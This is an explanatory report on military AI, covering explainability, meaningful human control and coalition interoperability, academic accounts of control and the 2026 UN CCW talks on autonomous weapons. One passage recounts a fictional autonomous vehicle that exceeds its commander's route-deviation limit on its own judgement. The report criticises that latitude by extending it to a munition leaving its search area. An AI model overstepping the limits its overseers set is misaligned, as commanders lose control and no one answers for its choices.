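# Explainability, human control and coalition interoperability as requirements for military AI

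## The three requirements and the systems they apply to

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search surveillance footage, recognise vehicles, rank possible targets and plan attacks. Some weapons use it to pick out and strike a target with no further human action. Governments, alliances and humanitarian organisations have three requirements for these systems. The first is explainability, which means that the people who build, approve or use a system can learn why it gave a particular output. The second is human control over the use of force. The third is coalition interoperability, which means that the system fits the equipment, data, procedures and legal duties of allied countries.

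Computer scientists have mostly worried about explainability, lawyers and diplomats about human control, and staff officers about interoperability, so each requirement has its own literature. In practice, all three concern how a military decides to attack something.

### The steps of a targeting decision

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) sets out the targeting process for the alliance, which now has 32 members. Deliberate targeting covers targets that staff already know about. Dynamic targeting covers those that appear during the current operation, usually within the same 24 hours. Headquarters plan in six phases, from the commander's objectives to an assessment of results, while units pursuing a target that has just appeared can use a tighter sequence of find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. In plain terms, both involve roughly six steps. For example,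 the process might begin when a drone films a truck that may be carrying a rocket launcher.

1. Find. An analyst or a program notices the truck and flags it for a closer look.
2. Identify. Staff fix the truck's position, keep watching it and establish what it is. They also record how civilians move around it.
3. Assess. Staff check the truck against the no-strike list and the rules of engagement, choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians nearby. A legal adviser reviews the case.
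4. Approve. An officer with the authority to engage says yes or no. If the expected civilian harm exceeds what that officer may authorise, the decision moves up the chain of command.
5. Strike. The crew attacks, but should cancel if it becomes clear that the truck is not military or that civilian losses would be excessive.
6. Review. Analysts establish what the strike did, to civilians as well as to the truck, and recommend whether to strike again.

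Militaries can use software at each of these steps. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commissioned a survey of such tools, *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. The survey describes programs that find targets by matching sensor data to the signature of a known weapon or by flagging departures from a baseline of normal activity. Others help identify people. For example, a network-analysis tool may mark a suspected fighter as a likely leader if that person receives far more phone calls than the rest. At the assessment step, a user enters the weapon, the type of target and the distance to civilians, and a program returns a collateral damage score. HCSS (2025), a think tank in The Hague, lists identifying targets, choosing weapons and estimating collateral damage as common uses.

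The best-known recent case is Habsora, or "the Gospel", an AI system that Israel used at the "find" step. According to *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy at West Point, Israeli officials credited the system with raising the number of targetable sites in Gaza from 50 a year.

### Autonomous weapons and decision support systems

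Habsora is a decision support system, meaning software that gathers, ranks or recommends but leaves the formal decision to a person. It nominates targets, and people decide what to do about them. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, after activation, can identify, select and engage targets without intervention by an operator. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a yearbook chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives this as the common characterisation, though states at the UN argued in 2025 over whether it should include the word "identify".

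Autonomy does not require AI. In *Introduction to Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, Schraagen gives the example of the Phalanx and the Goalkeeper, guns that defend ships at short range. They are fully automatic and meet the US definition of an autonomous weapon, but they can run on ordinary programmed logic. Many military AI systems also have nothing to do with weapons, such as those that schedule maintenance or sort job applications.

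The two categories are distinct on paper but harder to separate in practice. The same target-recognition program can mark a truck on an analyst's screen or guide a missile into it. The ICRC report also describes a chain in which one program identifies a threat and passes it to a second, which plans the attack and passes the plan to a third, which selects the weapon. Every component is decision support, but an error at the start can spread through the whole chain, with fewer people to catch it.

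### Explainability, traceability, predictability and reliability

Official texts often list explainability, traceability, predictability and reliability side by side, but they are distinct qualities. Explainability concerns the reasons for a particular output. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct afterwards the data, model version and steps behind that output. Predictability is the degree to which people can foresee a system's behaviour and effects before they use it. Reliability is how consistently the system does its task correctly in the conditions its makers designed it for.

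Suppose engineers train a neural network to label vehicles in drone footage, and it consistently gets 97 percent of labels right in trials over open desert. It is reliable there, because a commander can predict how often it will err. If it stores every image with the model version and the score, it is also traceable, because investigators can retrace any label later. But nobody can tell the commander why it labelled a particular truck a rocket launcher, because the answer is spread over millions of numerical weights. If the drone then flies over a snow-covered town, the labels can still be traced, but the 97 percent figure no longer applies and the network's accuracy is unknown.

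A program can also be explainable and predictable but wrong. The ICRC report mentions one that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Anyone can follow the formula and foresee the result, but the result will be wrong if the formula leaves out a headwind.

Holland Michel's report contrasts rule-based software of this sort, which always returns the same output for the same input, with machine learning, which may not. This contrast slightly overstates the difference, because a trained image classifier with fixed weights will usually give the same answer to the same picture. But people cannot foresee its answer to a slightly different picture, and Schraagen notes that small changes to an image can easily fool such a network.

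Even if a system is right 97 times in 100, an officer approving a strike on a truck needs an explanation, because that average doesn't show whether this truck is one of the three mistakes. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, an earlier study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Holland Michel (2020) argued that an AI system should both do what people expect of it and do so for reasons they can understand.

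It also matters who should get the explanation. Schraagen intends it primarily for developers and certifiers, and for users or regulators only in some cases. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, separates "internal transparency", what a military's own operators can know about a system, from "external transparency" towards other governments and outsiders. Allies do not fit neatly into either category. Marijan expects militaries to offer much more internal transparency, since details of how a system works can show an enemy how to deceive it.

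### People in, on and out of the loop

Human control is usually described in terms of a loop, the cycle from sensing to firing. With a person in the loop, the weapon attacks only when that person starts the attack. With a person on the loop, the weapon attacks unless the person stops it. With a person out of the loop, no human acts between activation and impact.

A decision support system keeps a person in the loop by definition, so that label reveals little about how much control the person has. The officer at the end of the chain of programs described above sees a finished plan that specifies the truck, the missile and the collateral damage score. Staff once reached each of these conclusions separately and could dispute each one. The officer is left to decide whether to trust the system as a whole, and the ICRC report argues that this gets harder with every step the software takes over.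 A conscientious officer may want to check the output but have no way to do so, which the ICRC calls the "rubber stamp" trap. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this worse, especially when the output matches what the officer already expected.

Militaries want these tools largely because they are fast. In one experiment from 2003 that the report cites, a planning aid cut a 16-hour planning process to 20 minutes. Quicker analysis can bring more information to a decision before the moment passes, but US Army guidance that the ICRC cites treats slowing down, or "tactical patience", as a way to reduce civilian casualties. In *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making*, Zhou and Greipl (2024) argue that AI decision support is new in this respect because the way the systems function makes it harder for people to exercise judgement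 at all. The ICRC therefore asks for more than a person's presence. Users should understand the system's limits in the situation at hand, have another source to check it against, have time to think, and be free in practice to reject what it recommends.

People can also have more control over an attack than their place in the loop suggests. Schraagen, drawing on work by Merel Ekelhof, points out that many people share control over an attack, at many points, long before anyone activates a weapon. A captain who switches on a Phalanx in open water, with no civilian traffic nearby and a good idea of what the gun will fire at, may control the outcome better than an analyst who approves a target without being able to examine it. Accounts of what makes human control meaningful differ mainly over how to capture this.

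### The legal rules behind the steps

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, is the reason for much of the checking in the targeting process. The principle of distinction allows attackers to target only military objectives, combatants and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The duty to take precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Before fielding a weapon, a state also conducts a legal review to check that its forces can use it lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires this review for states that have joined the treaty.

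Software can supply some of the facts these rules depend on, but it cannot settle every legal question. A collateral damage program estimates harm, but proportionality also requires a commander to weigh that harm against military advantage, which has no agreed unit of measurement. The NATO manual therefore describes its damage method as meant "to aid and not replace the judgement of the commander". The ICRC took the same position on computer tools in general in its 2025 submission to the UN. On distinction, lawyers have not settled whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome, a question raised in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026). If it cannot, explainability is a condition of lawful attack and not just good engineering practice.

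### Interoperability

NATO's *Interoperability* (2023) defines the term as the ability of allies to "act together coherently, effectively and efficiently" to achieve their objectives, at every level from a single engagement to a whole campaign. Allies can use different equipment, provided it can connect and exchange data. NATO lists technical, procedural and human dimensions, and treats information as common to all three.

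In the truck example, one ally's classifier might send another ally's headquarters the message "rocket launcher, 0.85". Technical interoperability means that the receiving system can read the message. Procedural interoperability means that the message triggers the same next step in both forces. Posey and Stenzel (2024), in *Technology and Trust*, count 1,149 NATO standardisation agreements, which gives some idea of the work involved. Human interoperability means that the officer who reads 0.85 knows what the number means and how far to rely on it. For NATO Allied Command Transformation, which is responsible for developing the alliance's forces, the human side includes whether people share a language of operations, trust each other and train together. Its *Interoperability is the Human and Digital Foundation of NATO's Military Power* (2026) adds that designers have to plan for interoperability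 from the start, because adding it later is slower and costs more.

NATO's list has no legal dimension, though allies need one. Legal interoperability is the ability of countries with different legal duties to operate together without any of them breaking its own. The NATO targeting manual leaves each country to interpret the law for itself and to attach national caveats, which are limits on what its forces may do in a coalition. National representatives at headquarters can refer a target back to their capital. Under the manual, staff who doubt whether a normally civilian object is serving a military purpose should presume that it is not, but the United States entered a formal reservation against that sentence. If an AI output leaves some doubt about whether a warehouse is serving a military purpose, two allied officers looking at the same output could therefore be in different legal positions.

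Allies may also be unable to see the same supporting data. NATO has no method of its own for estimating collateral damage and normally uses the American one. The technical weapons data behind an estimate usually stays with the countries that own the weapons, and the computer models may not be available to every ally. An allied officer can therefore receive a damage estimate but be unable to check it, even when no AI was involved in producing it.

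### What the evidence can show

Treaties, directives and doctrine show what governments demand, but not whether anyone complies. Technical tests can establish whether an explanation matches what the model did. Experiments show how people respond to a machine's advice, usually with no lives at stake. Allied trials show whether systems connect when everyone has prepared in advance. Evidence from wars shows what happened, though secrecy and the interests of those reporting it limit how complete and reliable it is.

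## Arguments about what makes human control meaningful

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on the UK's policy on autonomous weapons. Philosophers, lawyers and military researchers have since defined it in different ways. They agree that having a person in the loop is not enough, but disagree about when that person has to exercise judgement, how much they must know, and whether control belongs to an individual at all.

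### Control over individual attacks

In a background paper for UN delegates, Article 36 (2016) based the requirement for meaningful human control on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a fire button because a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not substantively control the weapon. The group concluded that some human control is necessary and that it must be substantial, and used the word "meaningful" for that threshold.

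The group lists four elements that add to human control:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- users who know what the attack is meant to achieve, how the weapon works and what surroundings it will operate in;
- a person who decides and acts while that information is still current, with some means of stepping in before it is too late;
- accountability, both for the commander and for the wider organisation that produces and maintains the weapon.

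Transparency here requires only that practical users can understand how the technology works. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, developed the same elements but also wanted operators to be able to interrogate a system about the goals and reasoning behind its actions. A neural network that recognises vehicles might meet the group's standard on a generous reading, but it would fail Roff and Moyes's unless someone could explain its outputs.

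Much of the group Article 36's argument about "meaningful human control" concerns the words that usually follow that phrase, "over individual attacks". The law of armed conflict addresses people, not machines. Its rules on precautions bind "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who must judge a specific military objective in the circumstances of the time. The group concludes that a machine may not go from one attack to the next without a new human judgement, however good its software is.

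This argument's strength is that it doesn't depend on forecasts of what machines will be able to do. Its difficulty is deciding how large an "attack" can be. One attack can involve several strikes on several objects, so a commander might try to call a week-long hunt across a province a single attack. The group fears this because a legal judgement can take account of specific risks to civilians only if it covers a small area and a short period. It doubts that legal reviews would catch the problem, since the weapon under review would already have loosened the tests that reviewers apply.

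Area and duration are therefore very important in this account. In equally complex surroundings, a weapon that searches more ground for longer is less predictable, because people and vehicles move and the commander's aims may change. However, a large patch of sea may be easier to understand than a small piece of land. The group gives no figure for either limit. Its later policy also includes a limit that is easier to define. Article 36 (2024) calls for a treaty that prohibits systems that target people directly, with further prohibitions and positive obligations to secure control over the use of force.

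### Control as soldiers already exercise it

*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, starts from weapons already in service. It describes a person who sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button every time a light bulb goes on. A human fires the weapon, but nobody would call this meaningful control.

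A fighter pilot who fires a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range depends entirely on sensors and computers, and may have only seconds to decide. But the pilot combines their data with knowledge of the weapon and the situation to judge whether the shot is lawful. Horowitz and Scharre derive three components of meaningful human control from cases like this: operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons; they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful; and proper design, testing and training give them effective control of the weapon.

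Horowitz and Scharre reject definitions of meaningful human control that few weapons in history could meet. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns on the issue, said in 2014 that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of rapidly aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre reply that people have fought without perfect awareness since at least the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. If control by this definition has hardly ever existed in war, its absence can't show what is new about autonomous weapons.

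It is reasonable to start from existing practice, but doing so makes that practice hard to fault. Horowitz and Scharre count at least 30 countries with supervised autonomous defences against missiles, rockets and aircraft, and say these systems have raised no significant legal questions in decades of use. Yet their own real-world example of an accountability gap is an air-defence system, the American Patriot, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 and killed the pilots.

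Horowitz and Scharre also describe a disagreement about the purpose of requiring meaningful human control. Some people see it as a way to ensure that weapons comply with existing law, while others want a separate rule that might make a weapon illegal even if it could obey every existing law. Horowitz and Scharre do not take a side, and CNAS (2015) told states at the UN that its analysis did not settle whether the concept was useful or necessary. The choice matters a lot because, if compliance is the only aim, the requirement would add little for a machine that reliably obeyed the law.

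### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) approaches meaningful control through the philosophy of moral responsibility. The goal is to prevent responsibility gaps, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines as cases where responsibility falls on no moral agent at all.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who asked when people are responsible for their everyday actions. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, the process that leads to an action has to respond to reasons, and it has to be the person's own. A phobia can prevent someone from meeting the first requirement by stopping them from acting on reasons they accept. A brainwashed person fails the second because the reasons they respond to are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio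 and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which people act, and turn these two requirements into conditions they call tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the relevant facts around it. Suppose a commander uses a system to learn whether children are present at a target. The system tracks their presence only if, across a wide range of circumstances, it would report children if they were there and would not report them if they weren't. A correct report in one case does not establish that. The paper gives the example of an image classifier that separated photographs of wolves and huskies without error, but did it by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

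Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system is in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. This differs from traceability, because a complete log could show which sensor reading led to a strike even if nobody involved had understood the weapon.

The same person has to understand both a weapon's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know the weapon's limits but assume that commanders will deal with them, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. This leaves a responsibility gap, even though the organisation as a whole has the necessary knowledge.

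Control in this sense doesn't make an attack lawful. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack can meet both conditions for control, which is why that commander is guilty.

### Applying the two conditions to an anti-radar weapon

In an invented case, a commander who wants to destroy the enemy's air-defence radars launches a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead, to circle for two hours over a square 20 kilometres wide. Its seeker compares radio signals with a stored library of radar types. When the seeker finds a match, the munition dives without waiting for human approval.

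1. Decide whose reasons count. The commander has reasons to attack and also reasons to hold back: a civilian weather radar is not a target, and a military radar beside a crowded clinic may not be one either. The officials who wrote the rules of engagement supply more. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition leaves open whose reasons are relevant, so somebody has to settle this before engineers know what to test.
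2. Check that the munition tracks the facts. Would it dive if the signal came from an enemy air-defence radar? Would it keep circling if a weather radar sent out a similar signal? Engineers can find out by running the seeker against many emitters, with jamming and decoys. An explanation of which signal features produce a match would help them choose the tests, as it would have with the snow, but the evidence is the pattern of results.
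3. Check that it tracks the reasons. Suppose ambulances park next to the radar after launch. The commander now has a strong reason to hold off, but the seeker detects only radio signals, so the munition will dive anyway. Better radar recognition would not help. Designers could add a camera and a link for calling off the dive, or the commander could shrink the area and the time until such an arrival is unlikely. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept changes to the surroundings as a remedy, and suggest separate lanes for automated cars that cannot deal safely with pedestrians.
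4. Find someone who understands the munition. The commander should know that it detects signals and not buildings, and which radar types it confuses. This takes explanation, but of the weapon's abilities and limits. Nobody would have time to read a reason for each dive.
5. Check that the same person accepts responsibility. If an engineer knows about the confused radar types and leaves the problem to a commander who has never heard of it, tracing fails, even if the munition did well in its tests. Training and clear orders can fix this, and more testing can't.

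Tracking therefore depends mainly on testing, and tracing mainly on explanation and training. If a neural network replaces the signal library, tracing would also come to depend on testing. Engineers could no longer read off which signals the seeker is likely to confuse, so the commander's understanding would rest largely on test results and would cover only the conditions the testers had thought of. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that machine-learning systems can satisfy tracking if they respond well enough, and leave people to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose.

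### Judgement before the attack

If a commander has judged an attack properly before launch, it is not obvious why anyone needs to control the munition afterwards. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a version of this objection from the scholar Roorda, based on NATO's targeting procedures. Roorda argues that commanders who follow these procedures will launch autonomous weapons only where the weapons behave as intended, and that those who launch them elsewhere are culpable, so a person remains in control and answerable either way. Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, holds instead that a human operator must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack.

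Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can work at a distance in space and time. A drunk driver, for example, may be unable to drive safely at the moment of a crash but is still responsible for it because of the earlier decision to drink. But they don't accept that present procedures are enough, since requiring commanders to consider the relevant factors doesn't make them able to do so. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to assess before deploying an autonomous weapon: its accuracy and explosive power, its ability to comply with the law in that place, how much supervision the mission needs, whether staff can switch the weapon off immediately, whether the enemy could tamper with it, and how well its operators have trained.

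Information also goes out of date, as Article 36 points out. In the radar case, the commander's picture of who is near the radars could be two hours old when the munition dives. Judgement beforehand can replace control during the attack only as far as the commander can foresee what will happen before the munition strikes. Roorda's argument is therefore convincing when the munition flies for ten minutes over empty sea, but much less so when it flies for two hours over a town.

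### Control as the work of a whole organisation

*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by the British defence scientists Boardman and McNeish, describes the approach of HFM-330, a NATO research group that worked on meaningful human control for four years. Under the group's working description, people have control if they can make informed choices in time to bring about a desired effect or prevent an undesired one. Control in this sense has six dimensions, each a matter of degree: freedom of choice, the ability to change the system's behaviour, time to decide, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what the system will do.

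No operator can secure all of these alone. The radar munition's crew depend on engineers for a data link that lets them call off a dive, on trainers for an understanding of the munition's limits, and on mission planners for the size of the search area. HFM-330 therefore treats control as something an organisation maintains through a repeated cycle of policy, design, testing, training, use and debriefing.

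The group's final report, NATO STO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, came out in December 2025. According to the news site Nordic Defence Sector, it identifies 17 methods, from design guidelines to measures of situational awareness, and stresses that there is no universal solution. It also includes a "bowtie" model, which connects the individual operator with the system, the organisation and society. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, several of whom belonged to the group, had already published such a model in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (2024).

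The group also drafted example requirements for people who buy and build these systems. One is that a system shall provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation, predict what the system will do, decide and act. Each project replaces the words in brackets with something measurable and devises a test for it. This is an advance because a contractor can fail such a test. But it leaves most of the original disagreement for each project to settle, and a team in a hurry could decide that four seconds is sufficient.

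Spreading control across an organisation has another weakness. Boardman and McNeish warn that people may control each system separately and still lose control when the systems interact. In a coalition, those systems may also belong to different countries.

### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, think that "control" is the wrong aim. They define it as a human operator directly supervising a system and being able to intervene. In battle, this may require a continuous data link, which the enemy can jam, and it gives up the speed that made autonomy attractive. They prefer to adapt mission command, in which a commander sets the purpose and limits of a mission and subordinates decide how to carry it out.

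In a fictional example from Hepworth and colleagues, an autonomous vehicle takes a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a deviation would add more than 5 percent to the journey time. A fallen tree then blocks the track. The detour would add 7 percent, and the vehicle's message to the commander doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it partway through. Hepworth and colleagues present this as "disciplined initiative", which armies expect of a good human subordinate.

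Using a rescue as the example makes the proposal look safer than it is. The vehicle exceeded the commander's limit because its software gave more weight to the commander's general intent. Few people would object when the aim is to save a life. But if the radar munition had the same latitude, it might leave its search area to attack a radar that the commander would probably have wanted to destroy. Unlike a human subordinate, the munition couldn't be held responsible for a wrong guess. Hepworth and colleagues themselves say that mutual trust, a central principle of mission command, does not apply to machines.

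Those who deny that there is an accountability gap argue that a chain of human decisions always leads to a system's deployment. That is true, but the chain may not include anyone who both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for it.

Their case against "control" depends heavily on defining it narrowly. HFM-330 accepts limits set in advance where real-time supervision isn't feasible, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require anyone to watch the weapon. Schraagen argues that meaningful control over machines is possible because their autonomy is always bounded.

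Advance control directives are a stricter way to command a machine that nobody can supervise. Hepworth and colleagues credit Devitt with introducing them in 2023, along with the term "meaningful human command". They are modelled on medical directives, in which patients record what treatment they would want if they could no longer say so. A commander would approve well-bounded actions in advance for a range of scenarios. For the radar munition, a directive might permit attacks on two radar types inside the square before 14:00 and require it to fly to a safe point if the link fails.

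A directive like this leaves the machine much less to interpret than a statement of intent does. This makes it easier to test and explain, and it shows who authorised what. But it covers only the situations its writers foresaw. Boardman and McNeish say that, to be meaningful, control exercised in advance has to account for moral, ethical and legal contingencies. The directive would need a line about the ambulances, and the munition would need a sensor that could detect them.

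### The objection that the phrase is too vague

Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition, meaningful human control could become "a pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that only appears to resolve the problem. Article 36 replies that critics focus too much on the word "meaningful", since "appropriate", "effective" and "sufficient" would also need defining. This point is correct but limited, and the UN talks have since moved to different wording that has the same problem. The law of armed conflict also relies on open-ended terms, such as "excessive" civilian harm, which officers still apply.

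Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, observe that international consensus does not extend to what makes human control meaningful, and they try to specify it. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, proposes judging each system by time, geography and discernment. Several accounts include limits on time and place, so these are the most likely basis for a rule that people could apply. There is less agreement about how much a person has to know.

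Conceptual argument has settled some points about human control, each of which needs only one good example. The light bulb example shows that a human action before every shot is not sufficient for control. The drunk driver example shows that people can be responsible for an outcome they could no longer control when it happened. The example of the wolves and huskies shows that a perfect score in one set of conditions doesn't establish tracking.

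Tests and experiments, not examples, are needed to find out how many minutes over a town are too many, how often a seeker confuses two radars, and whether tired commanders remember their training. A definition of control also cannot settle the dispute with people who believe that a machine should never decide to kill a human being, however accurate it is, because their objection is moral and does not depend on how the word is defined.

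### The moral crumple zone

The researcher M. Elish used the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, for people who absorb the blame when an automated system they barely controlled goes wrong. Boardman and McNeish connect this with "nominal human control", in which an organisation includes a person mainly to satisfy a policy, without giving them the time, understanding or ability to affect the outcome. This is a serious objection to any rule that demands a human decision-maker, because the easiest way to comply is to add a person without giving them real control.

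An army that worries about responsibility gaps, where nobody answers for a mistake, could easily close them by making the wrong person answer, which creates a moral crumple zone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that holding people responsible when they lack the relevant kind of control can be unfair, and that courts may find it difficult. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Article 36 extends accountability to the people who produce the technology and the information about its use. If the radar munition's library contains an error, the engineer who knew about it and any official who approved the weapon without warning the unit should answer for the result along with the officer who launched it after a half-hour briefing.

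These replies explain why nominal control is not meaningful, but they don't help an outsider recognise it. An organisation chart does not distinguish an operator who approves everything from one who makes real decisions. An outsider would learn more from how often operators reject a system's recommendations, and how often they are right to.

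## What the UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed and left open

Governments at the UN have argued about human control over weapons for more than ten years, and on 4 September 2026 they agreed on some wording. They did so under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 the parties told a Group of Governmental Experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The group was to draft the contents of an agreement and leave open whether it would become a treaty, a political declaration or something else.

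The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a first draft on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in 2024 and kept revising it. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Any country could therefore reopen any paragraph until the end, and several did so in the last week.

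The paragraph numbers changed along the way, which makes commentary on the text hard to follow. The final report is document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

| Subject | July draft | Text debated on 1–2 September | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Ban on use if people cannot anticipate and limit the effects | 32 | 32 | absent |
| Measures for human judgement and control | 36(a)–(d) | 38(a)–(d) | 36, as numbered hours before adoption |
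| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | 39(c) | 40(c) | absent |

### Which weapons the text covers

Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". The system must be able to identify, select and engage a target, and kill people by doing so, without a human operator intervening.

A few hours before the group adopted the report, In den Bosch said for the record that he understood this paragraph to depend on what a system can do rather than what its designers intended it for, according to a United Nations transcript. (Speech-recognition software produces these transcripts, so their exact wording is unreliable.) The group had considered proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function and did not adopt them. A ship's gun with an automatic mode would therefore seem to count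 even if its crew normally fires it by hand.

He also explained the phrase "specific group of targets", which appears to exclude some attacks from the description. A weapon is outside the description if the people planning the attack have picked out the group themselves, such as a particular enemy formation, but inside it if they name only a class of targets and the system decides which objects belong to it. The anti-radar munition from the previous section is inside, because it dives at anything that matches the radar types in its library. But In den Bosch gave no limit on the size of a formation, so the phrase could be read too broadly, as the group Article 36 feared the word "attack" could be.

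In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), on the blog EJIL:Talk!, the legal scholar Aurel Sari identifies a further problem. Earlier drafts used the phrase "functionally integrated" components, which excluded equipment that a weapon can do without. For example, a missile battery may receive data from a military weather station but can fire without the data. In den Bosch said that "operating together" means the same thing, but Sari doubts it. In a network, one sensor may spot a vehicle, a program elsewhere may confirm what it is, and whichever launcher is nearest may fire. These roles may change from one attack to the next, so nobody could say in advance which combination is the weapon.

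### The order of "judgement" and "control"

Until the last week, the drafts said that people need "human judgement and control" to use these weapons lawfully. Pakistan had explained in 2025 that judgement means applying the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions to an attack, and that control means being able to act on those decisions by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its target. In den Bosch proposed "control and human judgement" instead, and the final text follows that order.

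The new order matters because "human" no longer clearly describes both nouns. In the 1 September debate, transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel said that the old phrase encouraged people to think it required continuous supervision. The United Kingdom also favoured the change, saying that human mechanisms are only part of the controls an armed force needs. Pakistan objected that only people can set a search area, limit an attack's duration or keep the ability to switch a weapon off, and that dropping "human" suggests a machine could control itself. Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the paragraph later specified that human beings exercise the control.

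One important dispute was about when people must have control. The draft by In den Bosch allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from the anticipated effects of an attack that it would comply with the law. Pakistan pointed out that a commander could meet this condition by making a good-faith determination before launch, even if they could not restrain the weapon afterwards. Norway added that the law requires constant care, which can mean judging again when circumstances change. Both countries supported an Irish proposal that people must remain able to act on their judgement while the system operates.

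Singapore thought the proposed requirement impossible to meet in air defence, where threats can arrive within seconds. Norway replied that the proposal did not demand constant direct control. If the law requires a judgement at some point, someone must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon then.

Suppose again that ambulances park beside a radar an hour after the munition's launch. The commander's judgement at launch might be enough under In den Bosch's draft, but it would not be under Norway's wording if the law required the commander to think again. Singapore's objection is convincing for a gun that shoots down missiles over open sea, but much less so for a weapon that circles for two hours. Even with the gun, the law would rarely demand a second judgement, because the facts hardly have time to change.

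In den Bosch presented the report the following week at the CCW's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said it requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise them and which measures are relevant. Türkiye had already stated for the record that this wording creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control.

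The measures include limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation, but none of these limits has a numerical value. The ICRC noted during the debate that the draft set no maximum area or time, and said that diluting such general measures further would make them meaningless. Norway, Nigeria and others also wanted to restore a limit on how many times a weapon may engage before a person reauthorises it, but they did not succeed.

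It is less clear what happened to a safeguard against weapons that change their own missions. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the group to keep an assurance that only a human can change a system's target and mission parameters. The South Korean weekly 한겨레21 (Hankyoreh 21) lists a similar provision among those missing from the final report in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026). But Türkiye's statement, made hours before adoption, refers to mission parameters in paragraph 36(d). Either the group cut the provision that evening or it kept a weaker form.

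### The clause on predictability and explainability

The drafters removed the clause on explainability once, restored it, and then dropped it in the final week. Human Rights Watch (2026) complained in January that the text no longer included a provision for states to ensure that the effects of these weapons were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". The June draft included a version of the clause again. By 2 September it was paragraph 40(c), and the delegations spent much of that day discussing it.

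Mexico and Peru wanted to keep the terms. According to the United Nations transcript, Mexico thought they gave people the understanding they need for meaningful human control and accountability. Spain regarded them as cornerstones of compliance with IHL. Australia could accept them but was concerned that each word has a separate technical meaning. It thought a system has to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement, so it asked for a qualifier such as "adequately". France had made the same suggestion, and Singapore and Japan supported it.

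A qualifier such as "adequately" would have answered at least one objection. Türkiye said on 3 September that absolute predictability was not a realistic standard for systems that learn, and Pakistan replied that it was not asking for that. "Adequately" makes Pakistan's point explicit, but someone still has to decide how much predictability is adequate for a given weapon.

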